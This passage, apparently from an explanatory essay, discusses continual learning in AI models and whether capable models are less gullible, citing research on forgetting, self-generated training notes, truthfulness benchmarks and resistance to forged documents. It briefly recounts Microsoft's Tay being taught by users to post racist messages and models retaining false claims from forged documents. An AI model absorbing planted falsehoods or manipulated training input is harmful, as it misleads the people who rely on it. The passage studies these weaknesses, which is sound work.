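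Amodei also replied that there was a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two. One obstacle is that neural networks tend to lose old knowledge when they learn something new. In 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues trained a model on new facts, and its score on a set of general questions fell by 89%. When they changed only the small parts of a special memory layer most relevant to the new facts, the score fell by 11%.

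Also in 2025, Adam Zweiger and colleagues tried something closer to Karpathy's idea of sleep. Their model wrote its own study notes on a passage and then trained on them. It then answered 47% of questions correctly without seeing the passage, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But as it learned more passages, it forgot earlier ones. Karpathy sees another problem with training models on their own writing. He says that ChatGPT gives only about three different jokes if you ask it repeatedly, and that a model gets worse if it keeps training on such a narrow range of text.

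In August 2026, Mineault and colleagues still listed lifelong learning among the abilities that AI research had rarely explored. Commercial systems mostly work around the lack of it by saving notes and adding them to the context of later sessions. The notes preserve facts and preferences fairly well, but they are less suited to skills that people acquire through practice and can't fully describe. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who believes nobody can turn current post-training methods into real continual learning.

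Sutton's position is strongest on continual learning. He said that an intelligent system should keep learning all the time, and the leading models mostly don't. The mathematical results show that a model can do without lasting learning when a problem fits into one long effort, but many jobs don't fit. If the definition of general intelligence includes learning a job over months, the models haven't reached it, whatever they score on tests that take an afternoon. Amodei's forecast still has more than a year to run, so it is too early to call it wrong.

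Continual learning could also make gullibility more harmful. A model that trained on its conversations might retain false claims from them, much as Llama retained those in the forged documents. Microsoft had a crude version of this problem in 2016, when it released Tay, a chatbot that learned partly from the people who talked to it. Users taught it to post racist messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day.

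### Whether capable models are less gullible

Early evidence suggested that credulity grows as models improve, whereas an ordinary defect should shrink. In 2021 Stephanie Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions that tempt people to repeat popular misconceptions, such as what happens if you break a mirror. The best model they tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones of the same family, because they had learned the misconceptions better.

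Post-training reversed part of this. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that GPT-3 gave truthful and informative answers to the same questions about twice as often after training on human feedback. Bigger models had learned human errors along with human knowledge, and they needed a different kind of training to use the knowledge and leave out the errors more often.

Later results are similarly uneven. Of the models tested, the GPT-6 models were best at judging users' corrections, but Claude Opus 4.7, another strong model, often ignored a source's track record, and larger open models were no better than smaller ones at resisting forged documents. So capability makes better judgement possible but doesn't guarantee it. This favours Karpathy's account, in which models become good at whatever their training selects for. It also supports the view that developers can close the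 gap if they work on it directly instead of waiting for stronger models. Companies have a clear reason to make models reject false claims in fields where mistakes cost their customers money, but less reason to make them contradict a customer who is content with a false belief.

Learning from experience, as Sutton proposes, might help with some false claims. An agent that believes something untrue about a piece of code can run the code and find out, and a robot that bakes cakes at 450°F can learn from burning them that the temperature is too high. But it couldn't learn from baking whether a hot-dog contest took place in South Dakota. It would have to decide whom to believe, as people do for most of what they know.
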